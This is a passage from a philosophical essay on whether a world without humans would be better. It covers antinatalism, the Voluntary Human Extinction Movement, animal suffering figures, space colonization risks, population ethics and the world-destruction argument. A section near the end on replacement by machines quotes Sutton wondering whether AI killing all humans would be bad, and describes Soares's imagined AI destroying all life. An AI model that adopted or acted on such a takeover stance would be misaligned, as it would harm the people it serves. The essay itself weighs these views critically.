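Benatar (2012), in *Still Better Never to Have Been*, states that coming into existence is always a harm and that having children is wrong. Häyry and Sukenick also want people to stop having children and, like Benatar, would accept the resulting extinction. They rely on rational persuasion because imposing their view would violate the freedom they defend. Sukenick, unlike Häyry, would also favour the extinction of wild animals.

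Not everyone who opposes having children wants humanity to end. Lawrence Anton, an antinatalist activist, says that extinction needn't be the aim, though it would very probably be the result. Pearce chooses not to have children and recommends the same to others, but he thinks humanity will never agree to die out and hopes to remove suffering from life instead.

A person can also think an empty world would be better without concluding anything about what anyone should do. Strict forms of negative utilitarianism imply only that an empty world would be better if they only rank outcomes, and so does a threshold view when it compares an empty world with the present one. Someone who also believes in strong rights, including a right to have children, could accept such a ranking without accepting a duty to act on it. Utilitarianism adds that the right act is the one with the best outcome, which turns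 the ranking into a duty.

Metzinger himself draws neither of the conclusions that the machine in his essay reaches. He proposes a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, because copying a suffering mind could multiply suffering enormously. Gloor gives great importance to reducing suffering, but thinks a good plan for the future needs the broadest possible support, which probably rules out universal antinatalism as a goal. He would prefer a flourishing future with a little suffering, and thinks those who want to reduce suffering should concentrate on preventing futures that contain astronomical amounts of it.

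## The argument from harm to animals, nature and other worlds

Some people argue that the world would be better without humans because of the harm humans do to animals and wild nature, and the harm their descendants might do on other planets or to minds inside computers. This argument doesn't depend on human lives being bad, so the fact that most people enjoy living doesn't refute it.

### The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement

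In the early 1970s the American activist Les Knight joined Zero Population Growth, a group that urged couples to stop at two children. He came to think this was far too weak, arguing that couples who had two children were doubling their impact on the environment, not just replacing themselves. In 1991 he gave the name Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT, pronounced "vehement") to the idea that people should stop having children altogether, and printed the movement's first newsletter, *These EXIT Times*.

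Knight explained his reasons in an interview with Saracino (2019), *To breed or not to breed. Making kin toward climate justice*. He thinks humans are damaging all other species, and that changing our behaviour is necessary but not enough, because "It's hard to tread lightly with 16 billion feet." He also expects people to benefit, since a society with fewer children could take better care of each one.

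VHEMT has no membership list. Anyone who decides to have no more children can join, including a couple who already have six. Knight distinguishes supporters, who want a pause in births until the population is sustainable, from volunteers like himself, who want humanity to go extinct. He fears that any people who remained would eventually cause the same damage.

The movement rejects force. In the newsletter, Knight disowns anyone who tries to end humanity by involuntary means, and calls killing people immoral. He adds that wars usually lead both sides to have more children and often harm other species more than people. He also opposes governments that force people to have children. Romania tried to do this from 1966 to 1990, and he blames the policy for thousands of abandoned children.

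The damage people do to nature depends on how many of them there are and how much damage each one does. Cutting the damage per person by 90% would therefore help as much as reducing the population from eight billion to 800 million. Knight compares someone in an industrial country with someone grazing a goat at the edge of a desert, and says both can help most by having no children. But if the goatherd does only a tiny fraction of the damage, the way people live also matters a great deal. Knight's best reply is that people who had learned to live gently could return to their old habits.

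That risk is also a problem for voluntary extinction. If all but one person in a million agreed to have no children, about 8,000 people would still be willing to have them. If their community grew by 1% a year, it would reach eight billion in about 1,400 years. Knight replies that people don't simply inherit their parents' ideas, so VHEMT could persuade some of the descendants. But extinction would require persuading every group. He accepts that the odds are against this and counts each decision not to have a child as a success.

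Knight most values the health of ecosystems and the survival of species. He looks forward to a world in which all creatures are "free to live, die, evolve". Someone who cares mainly about the pain of individual animals might be less pleased with that world, since it would still contain much of that pain.

### Benatar's misanthropic argument

Benatar's better-known arguments are about the harm parents do to a child by creating her. His misanthropic argument is about the harm she will do to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it in three steps:

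1. We have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that inflicts pain and death on an enormous scale and will probably go on doing so.
2. Humans are a species of this kind.
3. We therefore have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

"Presumptive" means that a good enough reason can override the duty. The conclusion also depends on how humans behave, so it would no longer hold if they became much less destructive. His asymmetry between pain and pleasure, by contrast, would count against creating anyone whose life contained any pain.

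In support of the second step, Benatar cites genocides, everyday cruelty, pollution and the treatment of animals. He estimates that a typical meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. To support the first step, he imagines people breeding a new species as destructive as humans. Almost everyone would condemn the breeders. He infers only that people have a duty not to create more members of such a species themselves, not that anyone may kill its members or stop them from reproducing.

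An obvious reply is that people also do a great deal of good. Benatar answers that this good would have to make up for the harm to billions of animals as well as to other people. He also doubts that saving two lives makes up for one murder. Some children may do enough good to justify creating them, but their parents can hardly know this in advance.

Benatar also refuses to count benefits to future generations, because those generations wouldn't exist if people did their duty. The chickens that farmers might breed in 2170 wouldn't exist either, yet he counts the suffering of future animals as a reason against having children. He could defend this difference with his asymmetry, the claim that absent pain is good but absent pleasure is no loss. His misanthropic argument would then depend partly on the asymmetry and be less persuasive to people who reject it.

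### How many animals people kill

The best global figures come from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). Using its data, Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) reports that 87.9 billion land animals were slaughtered in 2024, about 11 for every person alive. Most were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

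The FAO records fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate how many die:

| Animals | Period | Number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals slaughtered | 2024 | 87.9 billion |
| Farmed fish killed for food | 2019 | 124 billion (range 78–171 billion) |
| Wild fish caught | Average for 2000–2019 | 1.1–2.2 trillion |

The farmed fish estimate is from Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, and the wild fish estimate is from Mood and Brooke (2024), *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* also cites a lower farmed fish figure of 77 billion, with a range of 29 to 149 billion.

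These are counts of deaths, and deaths are a poor measure of suffering. A chicken on a factory farm may be in pain for much of its life, while a wild fish lives freely until someone catches it. Most of the world's farm animals live on factory farms, often in painful conditions.

### May's conditional verdict

The philosopher Todd May weighs this suffering against what humans add to the world. He raised the question in a newspaper essay, *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* (2018), and returned to it in a book, *Should We Go Extinct?*, which he summarizes in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*.

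May imagines parents who know that their child will grow up to be another Hitler or Stalin. He argues that they ought not to have the child, however much they would love it. He then supposes that everyone's children will together do more harm than good, which might be a reason for nobody to have any. He weighs this against human happiness, art, science and the ability to reflect on how to live, and he thinks the world would be poorer without them.

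He calculates that an American eats about 22 pigs and 1,560 chickens in a lifetime. His figure of 65 cows seems to be a mistake, because the 32 million cows he says the United States slaughters each year come to about six per person over a lifetime. He acknowledges that predators often kill painfully, but thinks no other species causes as much suffering as humans do. He therefore expects human extinction to greatly reduce the suffering of other animals.

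May thinks the world might be better off without us if we can't find a more decent way to live in it, but he believes we could, and he doesn't conclude that humanity should die out. Governments could reduce factory farming while helping poor people who depend on cheap meat. Better education and employment for women would slow population growth and, with it, the clearing of forests for farmland. Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) made a similar point in reply to his original essay: if humans are destroying the world, "why not just stop destroying it?"

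In *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, a review of May's book in Daily Philosophy, the philosopher Ian James Kidd is less hopeful than May. He describes misanthropy as a critical judgment of humanity's collective moral condition, which doesn't require hating individual people. He suspects that cruelty, greed and indifference are too entrenched in human life for May's reforms to succeed. He doesn't see human history as centuries of hard work toward a just world that narrowly failed.

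Recent trends give Kidd some support. The number of land animals slaughtered rose by 1.85% in 2024, more than twice as fast as the human population. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) shows world meat output rising by 7 million tonnes that year, to 374 million. But Our World in Data reports surveys in which most people find common farming practices unacceptable, even in countries that eat a lot of meat. This opinion has so far done little to reduce the killing, though campaigners can appeal to it.

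If people are too selfish to give up factory-farmed meat, they are very unlikely to give up having children, which most would find a far greater sacrifice. So pessimism about reform makes voluntary extinction look even less achievable. Benatar addresses his argument to individuals, so this pessimism weakens it less. A couple can decide not to have a child without waiting for anyone else, and they can't be sure that a child they raised as a vegetarian would remain one.

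Ending births would help farm animals very slowly. In Swanson and Tayman's projection, about 4.5 billion people would still be alive forty years after the last birth. If the number of animals slaughtered per person kept growing by about 1% a year, as it did in 2024, the annual total would have fallen by only about a fifth by then. A ban on factory farming could help farm animals much more within a decade.

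Kidd also asks whether people should stay to repair some of the damage they have done. He admits that humans have been more inclined to cause damage than to repair it. Still, no other species could deliberately restore a forest or remove a pollutant, so some of the harm would last much longer if humans went extinct.

### Whether animals would suffer less without people

May expects that animals would suffer much less without humans. This is clearly right about farm animals, since nobody would breed billions of chickens each year. But most animals are wild, and they suffer from hunger, disease, parasites, cold and predators whether or not people exist.

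Many wild animals die very young. A female fish may lay thousands of eggs in her life, but in a stable population only about two of her young, on average, survive to replace their parents. A typical life in such a species is therefore very short, and if the young can feel pain, it probably ends in pain. Nobody knows whether newly hatched fish or insects feel anything, so estimates of suffering in nature vary enormously.

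If people disappeared, farmland would gradually turn back into forest and grassland, and more wild animals would live there. This recovery is Knight's goal, but it could increase animal suffering overall. Suppose the recovering land supported an extra trillion small animals, each suffering a tenth as much in a year as a farm animal does. Together they would suffer as much as 100 billion farm animals, more than the 88 billion that farmers slaughter. These figures are invented, and if wild animals' lives contain more pleasure than pain, their return would be an improvement.

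Fishing is just as hard to assess. The trillion or more fish no longer caught each year would still die, perhaps by starving or being eaten by larger fish. Those larger fish would also become more numerous and eat more small ones. It isn't clear whether total suffering in the sea would rise or fall.

A misanthrope can reply that the objection is to human wrongdoing, not to the total amount of harm. A wolf does nothing wrong when it kills a deer, but a person who mutilates pigs for cheaper meat knows, or could easily find out, what she is doing. Kidd draws on the philosopher David E. Cooper, who condemns cruelty to animals without adding up happiness and suffering on either side. He adds that human intelligence makes the verdict worse, because only creatures who understand morality can ignore it. This reply avoids the problem of wild animals, but it weakens the case for extinction, because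 people could fully meet the objection by no longer doing wrong.

### Suffering risks and the settlement of space

People may also spread suffering beyond the Earth. A suffering risk is the risk of far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. Brian Tomasik, who has written many essays on how to reduce suffering, thinks that space colonization would probably increase total suffering. Settlers might fill other planets with wild animals. They might also run computer simulations containing minds that can suffer, or build software that suffers without anyone noticing.

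The philosopher Émile P. Torres argued against space colonization in 2018, mainly because it would lead to conflict. As humans spread out, they would evolve into many species with different cultures, religions and ways of thinking. No common government could keep the peace across such distances, so each civilization would live in constant fear of the others. Torres called this condition "warre", Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century term for life without a ruler.

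Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that aggression and territorial instincts are products of natural selection, and that beings who had moved beyond biological evolution would probably lose them. He admits that conflicting goals and ideologies could survive, but thinks Torres would have to show that these commonly lead to war. He also argues that wars between stars would make little sense, because defenders would have a huge advantage over an army that had to cross interstellar space, and there would be billions of undefended stars to exploit instead.

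Distance also matters, because messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, while those between galaxies would take millions of years. Ćirković accuses Torres of using the problems of intergalactic settlement as an objection to a colony on Mars. He adds that future technology may also produce very different kinds of people on Earth, where they could attack each other much more easily. Preventing such diversity would require an oppressive government, which might cause more suffering than the diversity.

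Ćirković's reply is less convincing about digital minds, because they could suffer without any war. Torres suggested that with so many future beings, someone would run simulations full of agony. If 1,000 civilizations each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one would be over 99.99%. Ćirković objects that Torres ignores the happiness such technology could create, which he thinks would balance the suffering even on the most suffering-averse moral theories. But strict negative utilitarianism holds that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. On theories that do allow happiness to compensate, the answer depends on how much there would be of each, which nobody knows.

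Ćirković also warns that if humans don't settle the galaxy, aliens may do so instead and might cause even more suffering. This assumes that aliens exist, but Sandberg and colleagues thought it quite likely that humanity is alone in the galaxy. If so, our descendants' decision whether to settle it could determine whether suffering spreads there at all.

Even if Torres is right, the argument is only against colonizing space, and humans could satisfy it by staying on Earth. It would support extinction only if surviving humans were likely to colonize space eventually, whatever anyone decides now, and would probably do it badly.

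The conclusion could depend on a small probability. Suppose that if humans survive, there is a 50% chance they will one day halve the suffering of wild animals on Earth, and a 1% chance they will create, on each of 10,000 other planets, as much suffering as Earth's wild animals now endure. The expected reduction is a quarter of Earth's current wild-animal suffering, while the expected increase is 100 times the current amount. If the 1% were instead 0.001%, the expected increase would be only a tenth of the current amount, and survival would look better than extinction. No evidence available today could show which of these two probabilities is more accurate.

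People who survive could lower that probability by prohibiting cruel simulations, learning to recognize suffering in software, or deciding not to introduce wild animals to other planets. A pessimist can answer that the same people would create the danger, and that factory farming shows how little they care about minds unlike their own. Tomasik shares much of this pessimism but doesn't recommend trying to prevent human survival. Because many people care deeply about humanity's future in space, he suggests a compromise in which those who want to reduce suffering let others pursue that future in return for stronger safeguards.

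## What would be lost if humanity ended

Pro-extinctionists think an empty world would be better than an inhabited one. Torres, the philosopher who argued against space colonization, divides the opposing views into two groups. People with equivalence views think extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct, so nothing bad has happened if dying out hurts nobody and cuts no life short. People with further-loss views think being extinct is also bad, because something valuable has disappeared or will never exist. Torres accepts an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

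### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was far greater than the difference between peace and 99%.

In a world of eight billion people, a war that kills 99% of them causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds another 80 million. If every death counts equally, an equivalence theorist should think the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the difference between the 99% war and extinction. A further-loss theorist also counts what the survivors and their descendants would have had. Carl Sagan calculated that there would be 500 trillion future people if humanity lasted another 10 million years with a constant population and 100-year lives. If each missing life counted as much as a death,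 which is a strong assumption, losing them would be about 63,000 times as bad as the 99% war.

| View | From peace to 99% dead | From 99% to 100% dead |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Far the larger loss | 80 million more deaths |
| Further-loss | A terrible loss | Usually far the larger loss, because the whole future goes too |
| Pro-extinctionism | A terrible loss | 80 million more deaths, but a better state of the world afterwards |

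Parfit's ranking depends on the survivors recovering and then having a long future. If they never rebuilt, most of what he wanted to protect would already be gone once 99% were dead. As Thorstad pointed out, a high and lasting risk of extinction would also leave little future to save. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last about 1,000 years on average. At today's population, that means about 80 billion future lives, still ten times the number the lesser war would kill. At 1% a year, there would be only about eight billion future lives, making the two gaps roughly equal, even ignoring the time needed to rebuild.

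Most people don't share Parfit's ranking. Schubert, Caviola and Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Participants thought that human extinction should be prevented, but they didn't think it was uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allowed recovery. More of them thought extinction was uniquely bad when the species was an animal, perhaps because they then focused on the species rather than the victims.

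*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports similar attitudes in the United States and China. Most participants wanted governments to spend much more on preventing extinction, but ranked it alongside healthcare, poverty and education. The median participant said it should become the highest priority only if the chance of extinction reached about 30%. Someone who agreed with Parfit would probably set a much lower threshold.

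### Counting the lives that would never begin

Henry Sidgwick argued in 1874 that, for a utilitarian, one person's celibacy does no obvious wrong, but a refusal by everyone to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". His theory, total utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. A happy life adds the same amount however many others there are, so every happy life that never begins is a loss.

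On this view, the loss of future lives can matter far more than the deaths. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote that the absence of future generations would be the worst thing about extinction, far worse than billions of painful deaths. Some writers who expect people to settle space and run minds on computers put the number of possible future lives at 10^58 or more.

Adding up welfare favours humanity's survival only if the total, including animals' welfare, is positive. Mogensen points out that human lives may displace far more numerous wild ones, and cites a finding that land vertebrate species declined in number by 28% on average over forty years. If those animals' lives are barely worth living, a total utilitarian may have to prefer them to us. This resembles Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", which holds that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much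 larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

One way to avoid that conclusion is to set a critical level above zero and count only the welfare above it. A life below the critical level then makes the world worse, even if it is worth living. Average utilitarianism avoids it differently, by ranking outcomes by average welfare. Suppose a region could support either 10 people with a welfare of 50 each or 1,000 wild animals with a welfare of 1 each:

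| View | 10 people | 1,000 animals | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 1,000 | Animals |
| Critical level of 5 | 450 | −4,000 | People |
| Average, counting only these lives | 50 | 1 | People |

On a critical-level view, the decline of wildlife is no longer a strong objection to human survival and may even count in its favour, a result Mogensen calls astonishing. Average utilitarianism has the stranger consequence that human survival could count as an improvement even if future people had lives not worth living. If the average includes every past life, most of those lives were wild animals', and their average welfare was −2, then adding people with a welfare of −1 would raise the average. Most specialists in population ethics regard this consequence as a serious objection to the theory.

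Values other than welfare don't clearly favour survival either. Parfit expected the highest achievements in art and science to come in future centuries. Mogensen thinks averaging achievement is more plausible than adding it up. On that view, a long, comfortable decline could make human history worse. He compares this to the career of Francis Ford Coppola, which might have been a greater achievement if Coppola had stopped making films in 1980.

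Concern for equality can even count against human survival. If every pair of people with unequal welfare makes the world worse, each new generation makes it worse still. Gustaf Arrhenius suggests also counting every pair with equal welfare as good. A population with one person at welfare 10 and 999 people at 20 has 999 unequal pairs but 498,501 equal ones.

### What present lives get from later ones

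Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, gave a reason to care about later generations that doesn't involve adding up their happiness. He used "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. In one of his thought experiments, you will live to a normal age, but the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after you die. In another, everyone becomes infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, so no more children are born, though nobody dies early.

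Scheffler thinks that people who knew humanity was going to end would lose interest in much of what they do. The obvious examples in Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* are medical research, political reform and protecting the environment, since their benefits come later. More controversially, he suggests that art, philosophy and even the pleasures of food and sex might lose some of their value. According to Cholbi (2015), Scheffler expects people to "see less reason to engage" with these activities and to become less convinced of their worth.

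Most of us know we will die and still find our lives meaningful. If the end of humanity would drive us to despair when our own death doesn't, we depend in some ways more on the survival of strangers than on our own.

Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that the damage would be so widespread. Frankfurt argued that whatever we value for its own sake could keep its value. A musician might enjoy playing with friends just as much even if no future audience would ever hear them. The timing also seems to matter, because few people give up their work when they learn that the Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years.

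Even if Scheffler is right about our reactions, the harm falls on living people who know extinction is coming. An equivalence theorist can count that harm as part of going extinct, and it would not occur if the end were sudden and unforeseen. But Scheffler also argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. On this argument, the end of singing, friendship, jokes and acts of kindness would be a further loss. Kidd, in Daily Philosophy, has some sympathy for claims that the world would be poorer without us, but finds them hazy compared with the definite facts about the suffering humans cause.

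### Unfinished projects and moral agency

Some projects take many generations. Two common examples are a complete theory of the universe and world peace. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought humanity's adventure worth continuing and suggested that we might have a duty to finish important business, though he ultimately treated this as a personal preference. The argument gives no reason to continue once the work is done, and it has little force for anyone who doesn't care about the project.

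In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong our forebears, who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. But those sacrifices have already helped many people. Someone who died fighting for freedom in 1944 helped several generations to live in it, and it isn't obvious that they owe it to her to produce another generation.

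Hans Jonas valued humanity's survival because humans can take responsibility for what they do. We are the only creatures known to have this ability, which makes us, in his words, "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world", and he thought we must never destroy the possibility of life capable of responsibility. Unlike Sidgwick's reason, this one requires neither a large population nor a happy one. A single village of responsible people would preserve the foothold, as would aliens or machines capable of responsibility. Jonas still has to explain why a universe without moral agents would be bad, given that nobody in it could do wrong or fail in a duty.

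Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that we should want valuable things to last. This explains why people can want humanity to continue without wanting the largest possible population. But humanity's capacity for atrocity also affects its value. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended, because the species that committed it had lost its worthy status.

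*Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues that every view that gives humanity extra value in itself will run into conflicts. A possible example is a case where humanity could survive only if the next ten generations lived in misery, with no prospect of anything better. If humanity's survival had great value in itself, that might justify creating all those miserable people, but if it had only a little, it would rarely affect a decision.

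### When only existing people count

Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who rejected Sidgwick's conclusion, held that we should care about how well people fare, not how many there are. On his view, if everyone freely chose not to have children, it would be bad for no one, so we have no duty to keep humanity going.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar result from contractualism, a theory about what people can justify to each other. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) explains that in T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle must come from its effects on particular people, so the impersonal thought that the universe would be poorer without us doesn't qualify.

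Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilization.
3. It would cause existing people pain or death.
4. It would cause various psychological traumas.

She accepts only the last two, because people who are never born have no standpoint from which to object, and the loss of civilization is an impersonal consideration. The despair Scheffler describes would count as a psychological trauma. Beard and Kaczmarek object to her assumption that people who might have existed can't be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to exist. But if possible people did have such a claim, it would be hard to confine it to cases of extinction, since a couple who stopped at two children would also have to justify that choice to the third child they might have had.

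Equivalence views face a further difficulty. Suppose creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. Any long future will contain some miserable people, so it might seem that extinction must be better. Mogensen rejects this inference with an argument that compares three outcomes, where the numbers show lifetime welfare:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
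| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B isn't worse than A, because it only adds a life worth living. C is better than B, because the same people exist in both, and in C total welfare is higher and equally shared. So C isn't worse than A, even though Ann has lost a unit of welfare and the only other change is the supposedly neutral addition of Ben. A neutral addition can therefore cancel something bad, and billions of happy lives might cancel some miserable ones.

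If adding happy lives to the world is neutral, those additions can cancel out bad things in humanity's future, which protects this view from pro-extinctionism. But they can cancel out good things too. If humanity's art or moral agency gave us a reason to continue, billions of happy future lives might neutralize that reason. Someone who holds this view may therefore be unable to show that survival is better than extinction, even if every future life goes well.

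### Killing everyone and choosing to have no children

Equivalence views, which judge extinction only by how it comes about, and views that also count the lost future both condemn killing everyone against their will. A contractualist would say that each victim could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it, while Sidgwick would normally count the lost future as well as the deaths. For an equivalence theorist, even a painless, instantaneous end would be terrible if death harms the person who dies. Only an equivalence theorist who agreed with Epicurus that death does not harm that person would have trouble explaining what was bad about such an end.

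Philosophers disagree about whether it would be wrong for everyone to voluntarily refuse to have children. Narveson and Finneron-Burns see nothing wrong with it if it does no involuntary harm to anyone alive. Sidgwick considers it an immense crime, Kaczmarek and Beard think it would wrong the dead, and Jonas thinks it would destroy what we have a duty to preserve.

In practice, the hardships of the last decades would also fall on people who were small children when the last birth occurred and who never agreed to end births. Finneron-Burns could recognize their complaint. Benatar suggests a "phased extinction", in which people create some further children to make the decline easier on the last generations. Equivalence views could accept a gradual decline if it spared people this suffering, but a further-loss theorist would still object that it ended in extinction.

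### Replacement by machines

Humanity might leave a successor if it went extinct. Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successor. Some people would welcome terminal extinction if our successors were more capable than we are.

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award (Patel, *Richard Sutton*) and is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems through rewards. He has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed us all and humans turned out not to be the final form of intelligent life. He said that we had succeeded many predecessors and that it was "kind of arrogant" to think our form should last forever. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life.

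The comparison with our predecessors doesn't support a violent replacement. Our direct ancestors gave way to their own children over thousands of generations, without anyone killing everybody alive. Even if humans have no right to last forever, it doesn't follow that a successor may kill them.

On an equivalence view, the successors' qualities would do nothing to make up for the killing. Under total utilitarianism, by contrast, even violently replacing eight billion people with a trillion happy machines could be a great improvement, but machines that felt nothing would add no value. Jonas would need to know whether the successors could take moral responsibility. Frick's reason for preserving humanity could still apply if they were better than us in every way, because wanting a valuable thing to last is different from wanting the best possible thing in its place.

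Some people who judge outcomes by adding up welfare might object even to happy successors. Robin Hanson has described a future economy of minds copied from human brains, in which copies that exist for only minutes or hours do most of the work. If each copy had a lifetime welfare of 0.01, a trillion of them would add 10 billion units under total utilitarianism. With a critical level of 5, they would subtract almost 5 trillion.

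The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to Sutton and Page in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They care about minds of every kind, including ones that run on transistors and have values unlike ours, and they want humanity to build superintelligence someday. But they doubt that a superintelligence built in a hurry would be conscious, or that it would want to fill the universe with flourishing minds even if it were. Soares imagines an unfeeling AI that destroys all life in its path and uses the resources to stage endlessly varied puppet shows that nobody watches.

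Their example shows that intelligence and complexity aren't enough to make a successor's future valuable, but not how likely such a future is. They are confident that current development would lead to something like it, but others dispute that forecast. Nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine, so Sutton can't assume a good successor either.

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to wait until they understand far better what they are building. Even someone who cares only about the total welfare of all future minds could accept that, because if the future lasts 10 million years, a century's delay would lose only 0.001% of it. The risk of some other extinction in the meantime matters more. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 10% over the century. Assuming extinction and a worthless successor are equally bad, and the chance of a good successor is 50% today, the delay would be worthwhile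 if it raised that chance to more than about 55%.

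## Whether removal could be justified, and whether it would prevent harm

Even if a world without people would be better than this one, the case for removing intelligent life requires two more premises, that removal would prevent the harm and that it is morally permissible to bring it about. Most pro-extinctionists think it is impermissible if removal means killing. Whether removal would prevent the harm gets less attention, although an attempt to end humanity could easily leave more suffering than it prevented.

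### The world-destruction argument

The best-known discussion of whether killing everyone could be justified began as an objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If reducing suffering is the only duty, the ruler must use it. Smart considers this plainly wicked and concludes that the theory must be wrong.

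Knutsson calls this the world destruction argument and traces it back to 1955, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it against his own theory that no amount of good could make up for certain evils.

The objection is to the act of killing, not to how outcomes are ranked. It applies only to consequentialist theories, under which whether an act is right depends only on its results.

Smart thought negative utilitarianism was also wrong about single murders. A painless murder spares the victim all her later pain, so a negative utilitarian can object only to its effects on other people, such as her family's grief or the disorder that would follow if murder were common. Most people would say murder is wrong mainly because of what it does to the victim.

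Smart admitted that his example doesn't quite work against Karl Popper, whose remarks about suffering had prompted it. Popper also wanted people to resist tyranny and tolerate the tolerant, and a ruler who destroyed everyone would violate both principles. Smart answered that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and that there would be no long run after the weapon was used. This reply works only if tyranny is wrong solely because of the misery it causes. If people have a right to decide how they live, the ruler violates it even if nobody survives. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, in a chapter also called *Negative utilitarianism*, thought a charitable reader shouldn't attribute the bare theory to Popper at all.

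Another way to avoid a duty to end all sentient life is to change the theory that implies it. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) bases value on needs instead of pleasure and pain, and makes room for people's autonomy, so that the duty no longer follows. But if enough suffering could outweigh autonomy, the duty would return in a sufficiently terrible future.

### Killing everyone to replace them

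Classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, can say that Smart's ruler acts wrongly because the weapon would destroy a great deal of happiness. But Knutsson replies that their theory has a similar problem, since it can require someone to kill everybody and replace them with happier beings.

Suppose the present world would go on to contain 1,000 units of happiness and 300 of suffering. Someone could painlessly kill everyone in it, and could then either leave the world empty or fill it with a much larger new population:

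| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Classical total | Negative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | −300 |
| Kill everyone, leave the world empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone, create a larger population | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | −1,000 |

A negative utilitarian would choose the empty world and a classical utilitarian would choose the replacement, so both theories require killing everyone. If leaving the world empty weren't an option, only classical utilitarianism would require it, because the new population would suffer more than the present one and a negative utilitarian would therefore reject the replacement. In another of Knutsson's cases, the inhabitants live in a paradise where nobody suffers, but killing them and replacing them with slightly happier ones would still be right under classical utilitarianism.

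The philosopher Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many people had rejected utilitarianism partly because of such replacement cases. According to Knutsson, philosophers have barely mentioned these cases since, but still use the world-destruction argument against negative utilitarianism.

A classical utilitarian might say that her theory requires killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson answers that this means little until someone explains how to count possible situations. He also argues that the negative utilitarian would have the better reason for killing. People sometimes accept killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots a man about to murder someone, but hardly anyone accepts killing to create extra happiness.

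The police officer example helps the negative utilitarian less than Knutsson suggests. The officer shoots the person who poses the threat, and the people he protects go on living. Destroying the world would kill the people whose suffering was meant to justify it, along with everyone who threatened nobody. It is closer to the case of a surgeon who kills one healthy patient to save five, except that the surgeon's five patients survive.

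Some utilitarians say that good people should follow firm rules, including a rule against killing, instead of calculating the results of every act, because this usually brings about better results. R. M. Hare defended a view of this kind. Knutsson thinks it doesn't answer either objection, because the theory would still imply that killing everyone was right whenever it had the best results. It would only add that a well-trained person wouldn't do it. He also doubts that the rules would hold for a president or dictator, since a utilitarian might want an exception for a choice with such enormous stakes.

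Knutsson concludes only that the world-destruction argument gives no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism. He doesn't recommend destroying the world. A reader who finds both the ruler and the replacer monstrous can reject both theories, or accept how they rank outcomes but deny that it is always right to bring about the best one.

### Rights and consent

Benatar takes the second course, although he isn't a utilitarian of any kind. In an essay for The Philosophical Salon, he gives two reasons for opposing killing. The first is that death is a very serious harm to the person who dies, so no one who already exists can stop existing without being harmed. The second is that killing violates people's right to judge for themselves whether their lives are worth continuing.

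Benatar considers death a harm despite his bleak view of human life. He thinks creating people is wrong partly because they will have to die, so killing them early in the name of his argument would inflict one of the main harms he objects to.

Consent creates a similar problem. Many antinatalists object to birth because nobody can consent to being born. People who are already alive can refuse to be killed, and nearly all of them would. Someone who thinks it is wrong to impose life without consent therefore has reason to object to killing them.

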